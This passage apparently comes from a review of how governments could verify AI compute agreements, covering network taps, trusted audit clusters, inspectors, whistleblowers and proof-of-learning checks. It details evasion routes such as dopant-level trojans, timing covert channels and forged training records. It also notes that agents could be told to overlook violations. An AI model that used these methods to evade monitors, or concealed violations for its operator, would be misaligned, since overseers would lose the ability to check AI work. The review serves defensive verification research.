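External devices also contain processors, so they raise the same problem of trust as the AI chip, on a smaller scale. The prover may suspect that a tap built by the verifier steals secrets, while the verifier may suspect that one built by the prover leaves out information. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one design, as simple as possible and open to inspection. The prover would oversee the devices' manufacture, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. Cankaya, who works in the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, doubts that such vetting can satisfy two hostile governments.

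A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a circuit. Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each part conducts electricity. Cankaya cites researchers who built a trojan by changing only the dopants. Because they added no components and left the layout as it was, the change is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Inspectors could photograph a sabotaged chip layer by layer and find that the images match the plans perfectly.

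Others are less pessimistic about detection. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that inspectors can find even analog trojans, which work through electrical effects, by taking apart selected areas of a chip, though this may not extend to altered doping. One reader commenting online on Cankaya's overview suggested that analyzing the chip's random numbers would expose this particular trojan. That is doubtful, because a sabotaged generator can produce numbers that pass ordinary randomness tests but that the saboteur can still predict.

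A tap on an optical fibre is hard to secure even if its own logic is simple, because it first needs a complex signal processor to turn the light into bits. Cankaya estimates that securing such a processor's supply chain takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country's security agencies have to trust the result.

In nuclear arms control, inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner does not want them to learn how it works. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build a shared electronic system that both sides trust for this task, and have failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

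It is hard to prove that a device contains no trojans or other flaws, and governments use electronics every day without such proof. A jointly vetted tap might still deter cheating, because anyone who plants a trojan risks being caught by an inspector. But an attacker may need only one flaw that the inspectors missed, and a state can search its own copies of the device for one for as long as it likes.

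### Watching the other side's device

In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya describes a proposal, developed with four colleagues, that avoids shared chips. Each side uses processors that only it trusts, and the other side watches everything that goes in and out of them.

The main component is a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre so that two receivers get the same signal. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together. It has no transistors or software, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. In 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* raised the related possibility of having two or three independently designed devices compute the same commitments and alert everyone if their results differed.

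A verifier may supply a tap that hashes the traffic of a group of servers and sends out the hashes. The prover may fear that the tap will send customers' data instead. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of every bit the verifier receives. The prover can then hash its own record of the traffic and compare the result with what the tap sent. Any given traffic has only one correct hash, so the tap cannot hide a message in the hash without producing a mismatch.

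The timing of correct bits can still carry a message. Cankaya cites a calculation that timing variations on a link carrying one gigabit per second in large packets could convey up to 81,913 bits per second, or almost 900 megabytes a day. A malicious tap could also vary the wavelength or polarisation of its light. To prevent both, the prover places a gateway on the fibre. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, and sends the data on in batches or at random times.

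The prover's gateway could change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with what it sent.

Messages to the auditing computers, such as the verifier's choice of records to examine, travel over a one-way link, where an optical isolator lets light through in only one direction. For extra safety, the sending end has no receiver and the receiving end has no laser. Cankaya would also let the prover attach splitters on both sides of the isolator to watch for any signal travelling backwards.

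A prover could also smuggle out the results of undeclared work in the traffic between the servers and their users, because every data packet has a header with technical fields, and some of their values are arbitrary. The device that Cankaya and four colleagues designed overwrites most of these fields with fixed values such as zeros. It also holds packets for perhaps ten milliseconds and then sends them at full speed, which removes patterns in their timing.

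Some header fields must be unpredictable, because an attacker who guessed them could hijack a user's connection. The prover and verifier generate these values together. Each picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it. After both hashes have been exchanged, they reveal the numbers and the device combines them. Neither side can steer the result, since each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

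The team has tested the design only in a software simulation. The design controls only what leaves the servers, because rewriting users' prompts on the way in could change their meaning or make the service worse. A prover could still send in hidden instructions for undeclared work, though it would have trouble getting the results out.

The arrangement protects the prover better than the verifier. The prover can check every bit that leaves the verifier's tap. The verifier cannot read the traffic, so it has to trust guards and inspections to ensure that its tap is intact inside the prover's building and that no other cable bypasses it.

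### One request from prompt to verdict

Cankaya's June 2026 overview combines these parts into a system that records everything and examines random samples later. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The model runs on a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, and all data entering or leaving the pod pass through a tap. Cankaya describes what happens to such a request roughly as follows.

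1. The request enters the pod and the answer leaves it, mixed with other users' traffic, staff logins and file transfers. The verifier has to trust the guards and inspectors who confirm that the pod has no other connection.
2. The tap hashes this stream in groups of packets without interpreting it. Ideally its circuits are fixed, so that it has no software to attack. The verifier has to trust the tap, but the prover does not.
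3. The hashes leave through a split fibre, and both sides store them and note the time of arrival. The tap sends no times of its own, because the last digits could hide a message. The prover recomputes the hashes and has to trust only its own computer, its gateway and the splitter.
4. The prover keeps the original traffic, or whatever it needs to regenerate that traffic exactly. It may also write a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which prompt, answer or file. Nobody has to trust the manifest, because a later check will test it.
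5. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over the one-way link. The prover has to trust that link, which it can inspect and watch.
6. The prover delivers the matching traffic to an auditing environment, a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. Each side's computer hashes the traffic again and compares the result with the stored hash. The verifier has to trust the hash function and its own computer. The prover has to trust the seal, because a computer built by its rival now holds the user's contract.
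7. Each side's computer repeats the calculation with the declared model and compares the results. It then tests the work against the agreed rules, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list. Each side has to trust only its own computer's judgement.
8. The computers compare their verdicts and release an answer only if they agree. Both sides receive the answer through splitters. If the computers find nothing wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier picked. Otherwise it can point to the suspicious ones.

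The prover fails the check if it cannot produce traffic that matches a hash. An investigation follows if a repeated calculation gives a different result or if the computers disagree. When the computers disagree, no verdict leaves the auditing environment. The verifier's computer could disagree on purpose, because each deliberate fault can leak one bit to its owner, so both sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults are acceptable.

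The sample can be small, as with random inspections of chips. If 0.1 percent of requests break the rules, 3,000 checks give the verifier a 95 percent chance of finding a breach, however many requests there are. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 AI chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 checks would cover roughly one in 5.7 million.

Rarer breaches take longer to find. One million forbidden requests a day would be 0.006 percent of that traffic. A single day's audit would have about a 16 percent chance of catching at least one of them, and daily audits for a month would have a chance above 99 percent. These figures hold only if the checking software recognises every breach. That assumption is reasonable for an unapproved model but much less so for a forbidden use of an approved one.

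Because the hashes would reveal any later change to the recorded traffic, the verifier can re-examine it when better software is available. A cheater therefore has to evade future detection software as well as today's. Cankaya adds that deterrence still requires timely penalties, and an audit that exposes a secret model years later may come after its owner has gained what it wanted.

### Protecting secrets in a trusted cluster

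The auditing environment in this design is a type of trusted cluster, where a computer built by the prover's rival handles the prover's secrets. The proposals differ on who runs such a facility.

| Proposal | Location | Who supplies and runs the computers | How the prover protects its secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A site separate from the monitored chips | The verifier | It controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves |
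| *Verification for International AI Governance* | A neutral data centre | Both sides together | Neither side has access to the data inside |
| Cankaya | Inside the prover's data centre | The prover, the verifier and a third party each run their own | The data stay in the building, and all the computers must agree before an answer leaves |

Baker and colleagues outline a version in which someone the prover trusts manages an outer room around the verifier's equipment. This person supervises the operators, checks that nobody leaves with a storage device, and blocks cables and radio waves, perhaps with a metal enclosure called a Faraday cage. A bribe could defeat these measures, but the prover already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

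Limiting the verifier's computer to short answers protects large secrets better than small ones. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the computer could smuggle out one bit with each of 10,000 answers a day. Copying the weights would take more than four million years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take less than 40 minutes. Cankaya considers even a leak of fewer than ten bits potentially serious in the auditing environment, because the verifier can program some of the computers there. The monitored servers can tolerate a larger leak, because a prover would need to move more than a small amount of data to make much use of secret AI work.

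An auditing environment might fill only three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. If every data centre has one, confidential data never have to travel, but a leak could occur in more places. A few shared facilities would be easier to watch, but the prover would have to send them its secrets. Cankaya leaves this choice open. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the location also affects how each government views the possibility of the other leaving the agreement.

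Arms-control researchers have built systems that release only a short answer. One of them, CIVET, analysed radiation measurements from nuclear warheads and showed inspectors only a go or no-go result. It ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. CIVET is a good precedent for limiting what inspectors learn, but its task was much simpler than running a large AI model and needed only simple hardware.

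Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the shared facility unnecessary. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a prover could demonstrate that a particular model produced a particular answer without giving the model to a machine the verifier controls. Cankaya keeps this as a second option because the technique is still incomplete and requires a lot of computation. In a test of the zkLLM system, proving one pass through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, more than the 3,000 checks in the example above.

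Cost may therefore be a smaller obstacle than arithmetic. These proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions at every step, and no one has yet solved how to reproduce that exact rounding inside a proof. Standard versions also require the prover to publish the model's architecture, which a company may want to keep secret.

### Checking the prover with the prover's chips

The verifier needs powerful AI chips to repeat a sample quickly, and the most direct way to reproduce the prover's results is to use the same kind of chip. But the prover, or a company it controls, may have designed that chip. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this could defeat the purpose of off-chip verification, which is to avoid trusting the prover's hardware.

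Cankaya divides the work between a small computer that the verifier trusts and a fast, untrusted AI chip. The small computer gives the chip the input but withholds the output that the prover has claimed, so a corrupt chip cannot copy it. The chip does the calculation, and the small computer compares the result with the claimed output.

This prevents copying, but it does not rule out a flaw that both sets of chips share. If the prover's chips and the verifier's chips contain the same hidden function, a certain pattern in the input could make both depart from the declared program in the same way. Their outputs would match, and the verifier would conclude that the declaration was true.

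For this reason, Baker and colleagues also want to test results on other hardware. The prover could convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts, and any hidden function would then have to give approximately the same results as the honest program. The verifier could also model how the prover's chip should perform and look for physical measurements that do not match. Software that imitates the whole chip would provide another check, but one expert estimated that it would need around 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, so it would work only for very small samples. Cankaya's proposal to reproduce only the chip's arithmetic on ordinary processors is less demanding.

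The verifier can also control a few chips in its own facility better than thousands in the prover's. It can connect them to processors and network equipment from suppliers it trusts, protect them against known attacks and compare them with other makes. It might order a small number of corrected chips, though replacing the prover's whole stock with them would be far too expensive. A copy of a single pod may be enough for these tests.

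### What still needs trust and guarding

Cankaya claims that no chip needs the trust of both sides, but each side still needs a computer that it trusts itself. Under the overview's rule, a government should distrust any processor that its own country did not make and assemble, even after an inspection. The United States and China both have chip factories, but most countries would have to rely on a partner's equipment or findings. Cankaya also allows years for securing a single signal processor, while the system is supposed to be ready in weeks or months. States could shorten the wait by using hardened components they already have, such as those in air-defence networks.

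Comparing several computers helps only if they do not share a weakness, so Cankaya wants them to have different suppliers and little common code. A cheating prover would then have to take over the verifier's device, and perhaps a third party's at the same time. The prover would have to make the device produce believable records that also pass later audits, because the verifier would notice missing hashes if it were switched off. This is harder than forging reports with a stolen attestation key.

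In the online discussion, one reader objected that false alarms could undo this advantage. The overview proposes AI inspectors to judge whether a use is forbidden, and these sometimes flag innocent work. A prover could make its violations resemble the usual false alarms and wait for the verifier to stop taking alarms seriously. The reader pointed out that no later investigation can fully make up for a detector that is often wrong. This is a serious problem for rules about how people may use a model, but it matters less for a list of approved models, where software can give a definite answer.

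Another reader pointed out that a government could build data centres the verifier does not know about, so the scheme needs a reliable way to track chips. Cankaya agreed but left the problem out of the design, considering it more political than technical.

Inside the known data centres, the system depends on constant physical security. Cankaya would have the verifier monitor who enters, which machines they touch, the cables of its own devices and the outer perimeter. Sensors would detect unusual radio signals and sounds and send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters, isolators and seals. If inspecting a part destroys it, technicians should be able to swap it out immediately, so that the prover has no time to replace a doctored part before it reaches the laboratory.

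How to install the taps securely and how to power them are still open questions. Cankaya also doubts that seals alone will ever give full assurance against a state with unknown abilities, and therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment for as long as it is in use. The verifier could recruit guards and inspectors as spies, so the prover may insist on inspection teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

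## The case for people and inspections alongside devices

Cankaya's system needs guards and inspectors to keep the monitoring equipment intact, although it doesn't need a chip that both governments trust. Other researchers give people a larger role because they think neither on-chip nor off-chip devices can yet support an agreement alone. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a prover could probably get around both kinds of device until research made substantial progress.

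Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could switch off their data centres until the devices were shown to work. Or they could keep the data centres running under several imperfect checks, some technical and some human, and hope that if one check misses cheating, another will catch it.

### Shutting down first

If two governments agreed today to pause training, they would probably have to shut data centres down, because the tools for checking a running data centre are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview written as a non-expert, reaches this conclusion. Inspectors and satellites would check compliance, and the data centres could reopen once the monitoring tools were ready.

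Human inspectors can verify a shutdown because they can see that a rack has no power, even though they cannot see what a running chip is computing. A shutdown also settles three of the four questions, since chips without power do no work, declared or undeclared, and leaves only the search for other chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech procedure that could start immediately, in which inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave.

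A shutdown also stops permitted work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company under a slowdown that uses 51 percent of its compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research into more capable models. A shutdown would stop both. Governments would come under pressure to exempt hospitals or the armed forces, and somebody would have to monitor every data centre that kept running under an exemption. The government that loses most from the shutdown also has a reason to declare the monitoring equipment proven before it is. A hidden cluster becomes more valuable during a shutdown, because its owner may be the only one still training.

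Data centres could reopen in stages. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in verifying inference first, so that chips could serve users with permitted models while training remained suspended. Verifying training would allow some training to continue, but is arguably harder to do. Lui still warns against putting most of the field's effort into verifying only inference.

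Opinions differ widely on how ready verification is. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work beside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. It argues that these simple methods would make it extremely difficult to carry out a forbidden training run unnoticed. Dean and Larsen are less confident about company records. In their scheme, each company logs the chip-hours of every job. They argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think further auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with 200,000 H100 chips could hide the work of 12,000. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would take about eight months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

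The field is also young. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, described an early-2026 workshop of about 40 people as the first of its kind. FAR.AI's meeting that May drew more than 100. By autumn, some writers were addressing a wider public. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, complained that almost nobody outside the field reads the academic papers, and sketched how governments might combine the available tools after a "warning shot" (an alarming AI incident). David (in Somerville) recommends Tom Milton's October interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, as a better starting point than the written overview. David thinks the tools are worth developing even if a treaty starts with a shutdown, because the treaty becomes less burdensome and more likely as the tools get closer to ready.

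### Six layers of evidence

Governments that keep their data centres running need redundancy in verification. Baker and colleagues identify six verification "layers", defining a layer as a set of similar methods that could answer all four questions without any other layer.

| Layer | Source of evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The chip's own records | A flawed or sabotaged chip |
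| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Traffic that the tap misses or cannot decrypt |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus recomputed samples | A violation that fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who come forward | A few loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Accomplices who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Good counterintelligence |

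The chip and device layers need a different method for each question, but each human layer uses the same method for all of them, because an employee may know about a falsified record, a forbidden model, an unreported job or a secret building.

Baker and colleagues also list 15 weaker methods, such as financial audits, that could supplement the layers. A prover that evades one of these may expose itself to a stronger check. For example, it could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, but it might then have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees could reveal the project.

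### What independence is worth

Suppose three checks each catch half of all violations. If the checks are independent, a violation escapes all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so together they catch 87.5 percent.

Now suppose that all three depend on the same guards, and that in 40 percent of cases the prover bribes the guards and defeats every check. Each check can still catch half of all violations if it catches five out of six in the remaining cases. But the combined detection rate is now

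0.6 × (1 − (1/6)³) ≈ 0.60.

Adding more checks behind the same guards could never raise the chance of detection above 60 percent. Only the independent checks would deter a prover that stands to gain 100 units from a violation and lose 150 if caught, because deterring it takes a detection risk above 67 percent.

Two layers are independent to the extent that defeating one does not make it easier to defeat the other. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent" because each rests on different assumptions. For example, a stolen attestation key does not stop an engineer from reporting a violation. But network taps and power sensors may sit behind the same guards and send their evidence to the same trusted cluster. Whistleblower programmes and interviews draw on the same staff, so a small, loyal team could defeat both. The six layers therefore provide less assurance than six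 fully independent checks would.

People and inspections can also make devices harder to defeat. To get around on-chip security, a state needs people to find or design a flaw, tamper with chips, or slip an altered design into production. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Using both methods can therefore catch more cheating than the calculation for independent checks suggests, since the schemes that get past the device may be the ones with the most witnesses.

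### Informants, interviews and intelligence

An engineer who helps train a model on chips that her employer declared as serving users cannot recognise the violation unless she knows what the employer declared. Baker and colleagues would therefore let employees see some of the declarations in confidence. They would also give staff regular in-person contact with the verifier, to make it harder for a state to silence them. If every employee meets an inspector privately once a month, a meeting does not mark anyone as an informant, and the inspectors will notice when somebody stops coming.

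The engineer only needs to tell the verifier, not the public, that the declaration for her cluster does not match her work. She does not have to hand over any code or data. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could encourage her to come forward, but anonymity offers little protection if only five people knew about the run. The verifier could help hide her role by sending inspectors to her data centre on what looks like a routine visit.

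Interviews can also expose violations that employees are trying to conceal. An inspector might ask five engineers separately what a cluster was doing in a particular week and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues expect that people who have agreed on a lie may struggle to tell it convincingly. More reliable lie detectors would help, but they decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology. They suggest limiting interviews to agreed topics to protect the prover's secrets. However, this makes the answers easier to rehearse. A national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers to reassure the prover about spies.

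Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the prover's cooperation. Baker and colleagues would leave espionage to national agencies, because these have decades of experience and because an international body with permission to spy would expose its members to new risks. But secret evidence is harder for other countries to check. A government that accuses a rival must either reveal how it got its evidence or ask others to trust it. Countries with weak intelligence services might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has an interest in exposing the other's violations. This would not work if the two agreed to keep quiet.

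### How many people would know

Published credits give a rough idea of how many people worked on large models in 2023 and 2024. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies did not define "contributor" consistently, and their lists probably leave out many people who could have noticed a violation, such as data-centre technicians and suppliers' staff.

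Suppose that each of 287 people has a 1 percent chance of reporting a forbidden project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94 percent. With 20 people, it falls to 18 percent. With 287 people who each have a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, it is 25 percent. The prover can therefore reduce the risk of a report by using fewer people or choosing more loyal ones.

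Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective and point to strong precedents. The closest is nuclear inspection, where IAEA inspectors use tamper-evident cameras and visit facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms. But Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, which is a reason to combine human sources rather than rely on inspectors alone.

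AI Frontiers adds the example of banks, where inspectors can question employees about their work. The comparison fits a domestic regulator better than an international agreement, because a bank cannot normally count on its own government to help it deceive the inspector. In a June 2026 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Tim Fist, a co-author of the CNAS report on chip security, cited seismic monitoring, which helped make the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty possible, as a precedent for verification by technology. But a training run produces no signal comparable to the vibrations that an underground explosion sends across borders, so a verifier of AI compute needs people inside more than a test-ban verifier does.

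### Small teams and loyal staff

The Center for Humane Technology podcast also raised the worry that a government will promise to comply and then build the forbidden system as a "black project" in an underground bunker. The government could restrict the work to a small group of vetted people under surveillance and tell each person only what their job requires. Few of them would know what the chips were for, and those few might approve of the violation, especially if they believed that the rival was cheating too.

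Baker and colleagues accept that the effectiveness of human sources is unclear and depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. But they argue that evading the other checks tends to involve more people. A hidden site needs builders and suppliers as well as AI researchers. Even a training run spread across thousands of consumer devices, which monitoring of AI chips would miss, would probably need many accomplices. This argument is weaker for a declared data centre, where the building, the electricity supply and most of the staff already have an innocent explanation. A prover may need only a small team to start an undeclared job there.

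Some employees do make sacrifices to speak out. Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Hyams, 2026, *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*). But he was warning about the dangers of AI in general, not revealing a hidden breach of any rule. An informant inside a secret state project would also face far greater risks than a researcher who leaves an American company.

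### When AI agents do the engineering

The contributor counts date from before AI agents wrote most of the code at the leading companies. A forbidden project may now need far fewer engineers. If automation cut the team in the example from 287 people to 20, the chance of a report would fall from 94 to 18 percent, even if each person remained just as likely to report.

Baker and colleagues reply that some people would remain even if AI could do all the engineering: leaders, the workers who build and maintain data centres, and the staff who oversee AI systems in use. Many of them would be less useful as sources than the engineers AI had replaced. Leaders are probably the most committed to the project, and a maintenance technician may not know what the chips are computing. Human sources may therefore still help to find secret data centres long after they have stopped being much help in detecting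 undeclared jobs in known ones.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train all AI agents that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A prover could remove this behaviour, but the people who did so would be new potential whistleblowers. There might be only a handful of them, though, and the verifier would still have to establish which model the prover was using. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a few years of research could probably make AI systems as capable as those of the time refuse to violate international agreements. They thought this might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems.

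AI agents could also work for the verifier. A human auditor who examines a prover's code and data will remember what they contain, so one proposal is to physically isolate volunteer auditors. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI auditor's memory can be wiped. Such an agent could also devise new tests as it learned more, if it were reliable enough. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors might direct a company's own agents to search its files for violations, or use trusted outside agents. Against a hostile state, only outside agents make sense, because the prover could tell its own agents what to overlook. Even a trustworthy agent can only examine the records it receives, so as automation removes human witnesses, the verifier depends more on technical proof that those records are genuine.

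## Whether a declared workload can be confirmed by recomputing it

Suppose the prover declares that 8,000 of its chips trained a model in the spring, and takes the code, the data and the finished weights to a trusted cluster. The verifier can repeat part of the calculation there and compare the results. If they match, the record is faithful, meaning the declared work does give the declared result. But the prover could have trained the model on forbidden data and then constructed an innocent record that leads to the same weights. The verifier must therefore also show that the record is unique, meaning nobody could in practice have produced it without doing the declared work.

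Baker and colleagues take these two conditions from Choi and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed a way to prove which data a model was trained on. Rerunning random samples tests whether a record is faithful. To test whether it is unique, the verifier adds constraints, which are rules that a forged record would probably break. Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen but are unsure which would be enough.

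### What the verifier reruns

Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model partway through training. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one, trains it on the data that the prover says came next, and compares the result with the later one. The verifier can rerun the intervals between checkpoints in any order, because each starts from a saved state.

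This takes much less compute than repeating the whole run, but it is still a lot of work for a small cluster. For a run of 10^26 FLOP divided into 10,000 equal intervals, 1,000 H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about seven hours to recompute one interval and 87 days to recompute 300. If the prover saved checkpoints ten times as often, 300 intervals would take less than nine days, but the 100,000 checkpoints, at two terabytes each, would fill 200 petabytes. At the 2024 price that Baker and colleagues cite, $90 for a two-terabyte drive, the drives would cost $9 million, compared with roughly $140 million for the run itself at their figure of $2 per chip-hour.

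Inference is easier to divide up, because the verifier can rerun a random sample of requests, as in Cankaya's system. The verifier can also rerun parts of some other programs, such as the steps of a physics simulation between two saved states.

To allow recomputation, the prover has to keep the prompts, and Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them adds about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a large model. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Prompts may contain medical records or classified intelligence, and some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored. To reduce this problem, the verifier could pick requests from a list of hashes without seeing the data. The prover would then keep only the chosen requests, perhaps for a few days. But if the verifier announces its choices while the work is still going on, the prover can adjust the rest of the work to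 suit them.

### How many samples are enough

If a share f of the items in a record is false and the verifier reruns n random items, its chance of finding at least one false item is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 percent of the record is forged (f = 1 percent), a single check has a 99 percent chance of missing the forgery. With 300 checks (n = 300), the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of detecting it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This probability hardly depends on the length of the record, as with Cankaya's audits of user requests.

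A forger can exploit this by keeping the false share small. Suppose the prover joins pieces of three training runs and presents them as one run of 10,000 intervals. Every interval within a piece is genuine and gives a matching result when rerun. Only the two joins are false, so f is 0.02 percent, and 300 checks have about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the verifier would have to rerun about 7,800 intervals, more than three-quarters of the training.

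Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computation on every interval, in addition to more demanding tests on a few. For example, the verifier can measure how far the weights moved between each pair of checkpoints. This takes far less computation than training, and a join between unrelated models would appear as a sudden jump. A forger could hide the jump by spreading the change over many intervals, but that would raise f, the share of intervals that are false. If the transition takes 100 intervals, f is back at 1 percent and random checks work, unless the forger can also make the false intervals rerun correctly. Much of the research since 2021 has been about whether a forger can do that.

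### Proof-of-learning and its forgers

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) sets out the basic method, which was intended to help settle disputes over who owns a model and to check training that a customer had paid someone else to do. The trainer records the model's intermediate states, the data points used to reach each state, signatures of those data points, and settings such as architecture. A thief who copies the finished weights does not have this history. Jia and colleagues wanted a record that adds little computation to training, takes less work to check than to produce, and suits many kinds of model.

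Honest reruns rarely agree to the last digit, so the check needs a tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid record as

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε.

Here θᵢ is the model at one checkpoint, xᵢ is the data that came next, and g is the training procedure. The verifier runs g on θᵢ and xᵢ, measures the distance d between the result and the declared next checkpoint θᵢ₊₁, and accepts the interval if d is at most ε.

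Other researchers published an attack within months. Papernot, who had worked on the original proposal, also co-wrote a follow-up, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). *PoLO* (2025), a later scheme, explains in general terms that the attacks rely on the verifier rerunning only some of the steps and accepting checkpoints that lie close enough together. A forger who already has the finished weights can look for invented checkpoints and data that pass these checks.

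In an ownership dispute, a thief gains little from a forgery that takes more computing power than honest training. But in arms control, a government that has secretly trained a forbidden model may be willing to use as much computing power again to hide it. Choi and colleagues' version, proof-of-training-data, addresses this harder problem. Baker and colleagues point out that compute accounting could make the problem easier. If the verifier knows that nearly all the prover's chips were busy with declared work, it also knows that the prover had little computing power left for a forgery. However, compute accounting depends on checking that the declared work was real, so a mistake in either method weakens the other.

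### Constraints on a forged record

Choi and colleagues' most important constraints stop the prover from choosing its own starting weights and data order, both of which are normally random in training. A prover that chose them could search for a combination that leads to weights it already has. That search becomes much harder if the randomness comes from a number that neither side controls and the prover has to commit to its dataset before learning the number. Baker and colleagues write that a random data order defeats any attack that depends on a carefully arranged sequence.

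Choi and colleagues also use the fact that a model memorises recent training data more than one would otherwise expect. The verifier can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the prover says came just before it. This helps when the prover has altered the list of data but not the checkpoints. Their experiments supported these defences, though Baker and colleagues describe the tests so far as limited.

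| Constraint | What it prevents or exposes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | A start chosen to lead to a known result | Irrelevant to inference |
| Random data order | A sequence arranged to steer the weights | Unsuitable for data that the model generates during training |
| Memory of recent data | Checkpoints that never saw the declared data | Relies on an observed tendency |
| No sudden jumps in the weights | Joins between different runs | A forger may smooth the join |
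| Expected improvement with scale | Checkpoints that are too good or too bad for their stage | Predictions are imprecise |
| Match with values logged during the run | Records rewritten afterwards | Needs a secure network tap or chip |
| Little spare compute | Expensive forgeries | Needs reliable compute accounting |

If a network tap records the hash commitments described earlier while training is under way, a forger must produce false values at the same pace as the real run instead of waiting for the finished weights and working backwards. The verifier can tighten the timing further by supplying fresh values that the prover must use in the calculation, which shows that the results did not exist before those values were supplied.

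A prover can also cheat through its program. "Training" code could read ready-made weights hidden in the dataset and copy them into the model, and a rerun of that code would match perfectly. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier accept only code with the structure of ordinary training:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ), with gᵢ = ∇L(f(Wᵢ, Xᵢ)).

The model f, with weights Wᵢ, processes a batch of data Xᵢ, and L measures its error. The gradient gᵢ describes how the error changes as each weight changes, and the update rule u turns the gradients so far into the next change to the weights. The verifier can compute the gradient with its own code and limit u to, say, 10,000 characters of Python, which leaves little room to hide a copy of the weights. It can then concentrate on f, where the prover still has the most freedom.

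Inference code could contain a hidden function that sends questions about safety to a safer model than the declared one. Finding every hidden function in a program is extremely difficult, but Baker and colleagues note that the verifier has the easier task of determining whether one affected the requests in its sample. The verifier can also require that the intermediate values, as well as the answers, match when the work is recomputed.

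These defences were designed against known attacks, and nobody has proved that they would stop a new one. Recent schemes are meant to reduce what the verifier must take on trust. *PoLO* replaces rerunning with watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the model. The trainer embeds one at each stage of training, derived from the previous one, and the verifier checks the watermark and the model's accuracy. This avoids attacks on reruns, but the verifier no longer checks the dataset, so the scheme is better suited to settling ownership disputes than to enforcing rules about training data. *OVIG* (2026) uses signals from the gradients to check the integrity of training.

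*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a system in which the verifier relies on hashing steps that take little compute, instead of trusting the compute-intensive training procedure. It assumes a malicious trainer who fully controls the training script, data, memory and storage, but has only an ordinary user's access to the machine. A government that owns the data centre can also open the servers and may influence the firmware. Against such a government, the hashing steps would need their own protection, such as an external tap.

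### Training on data that the model makes itself

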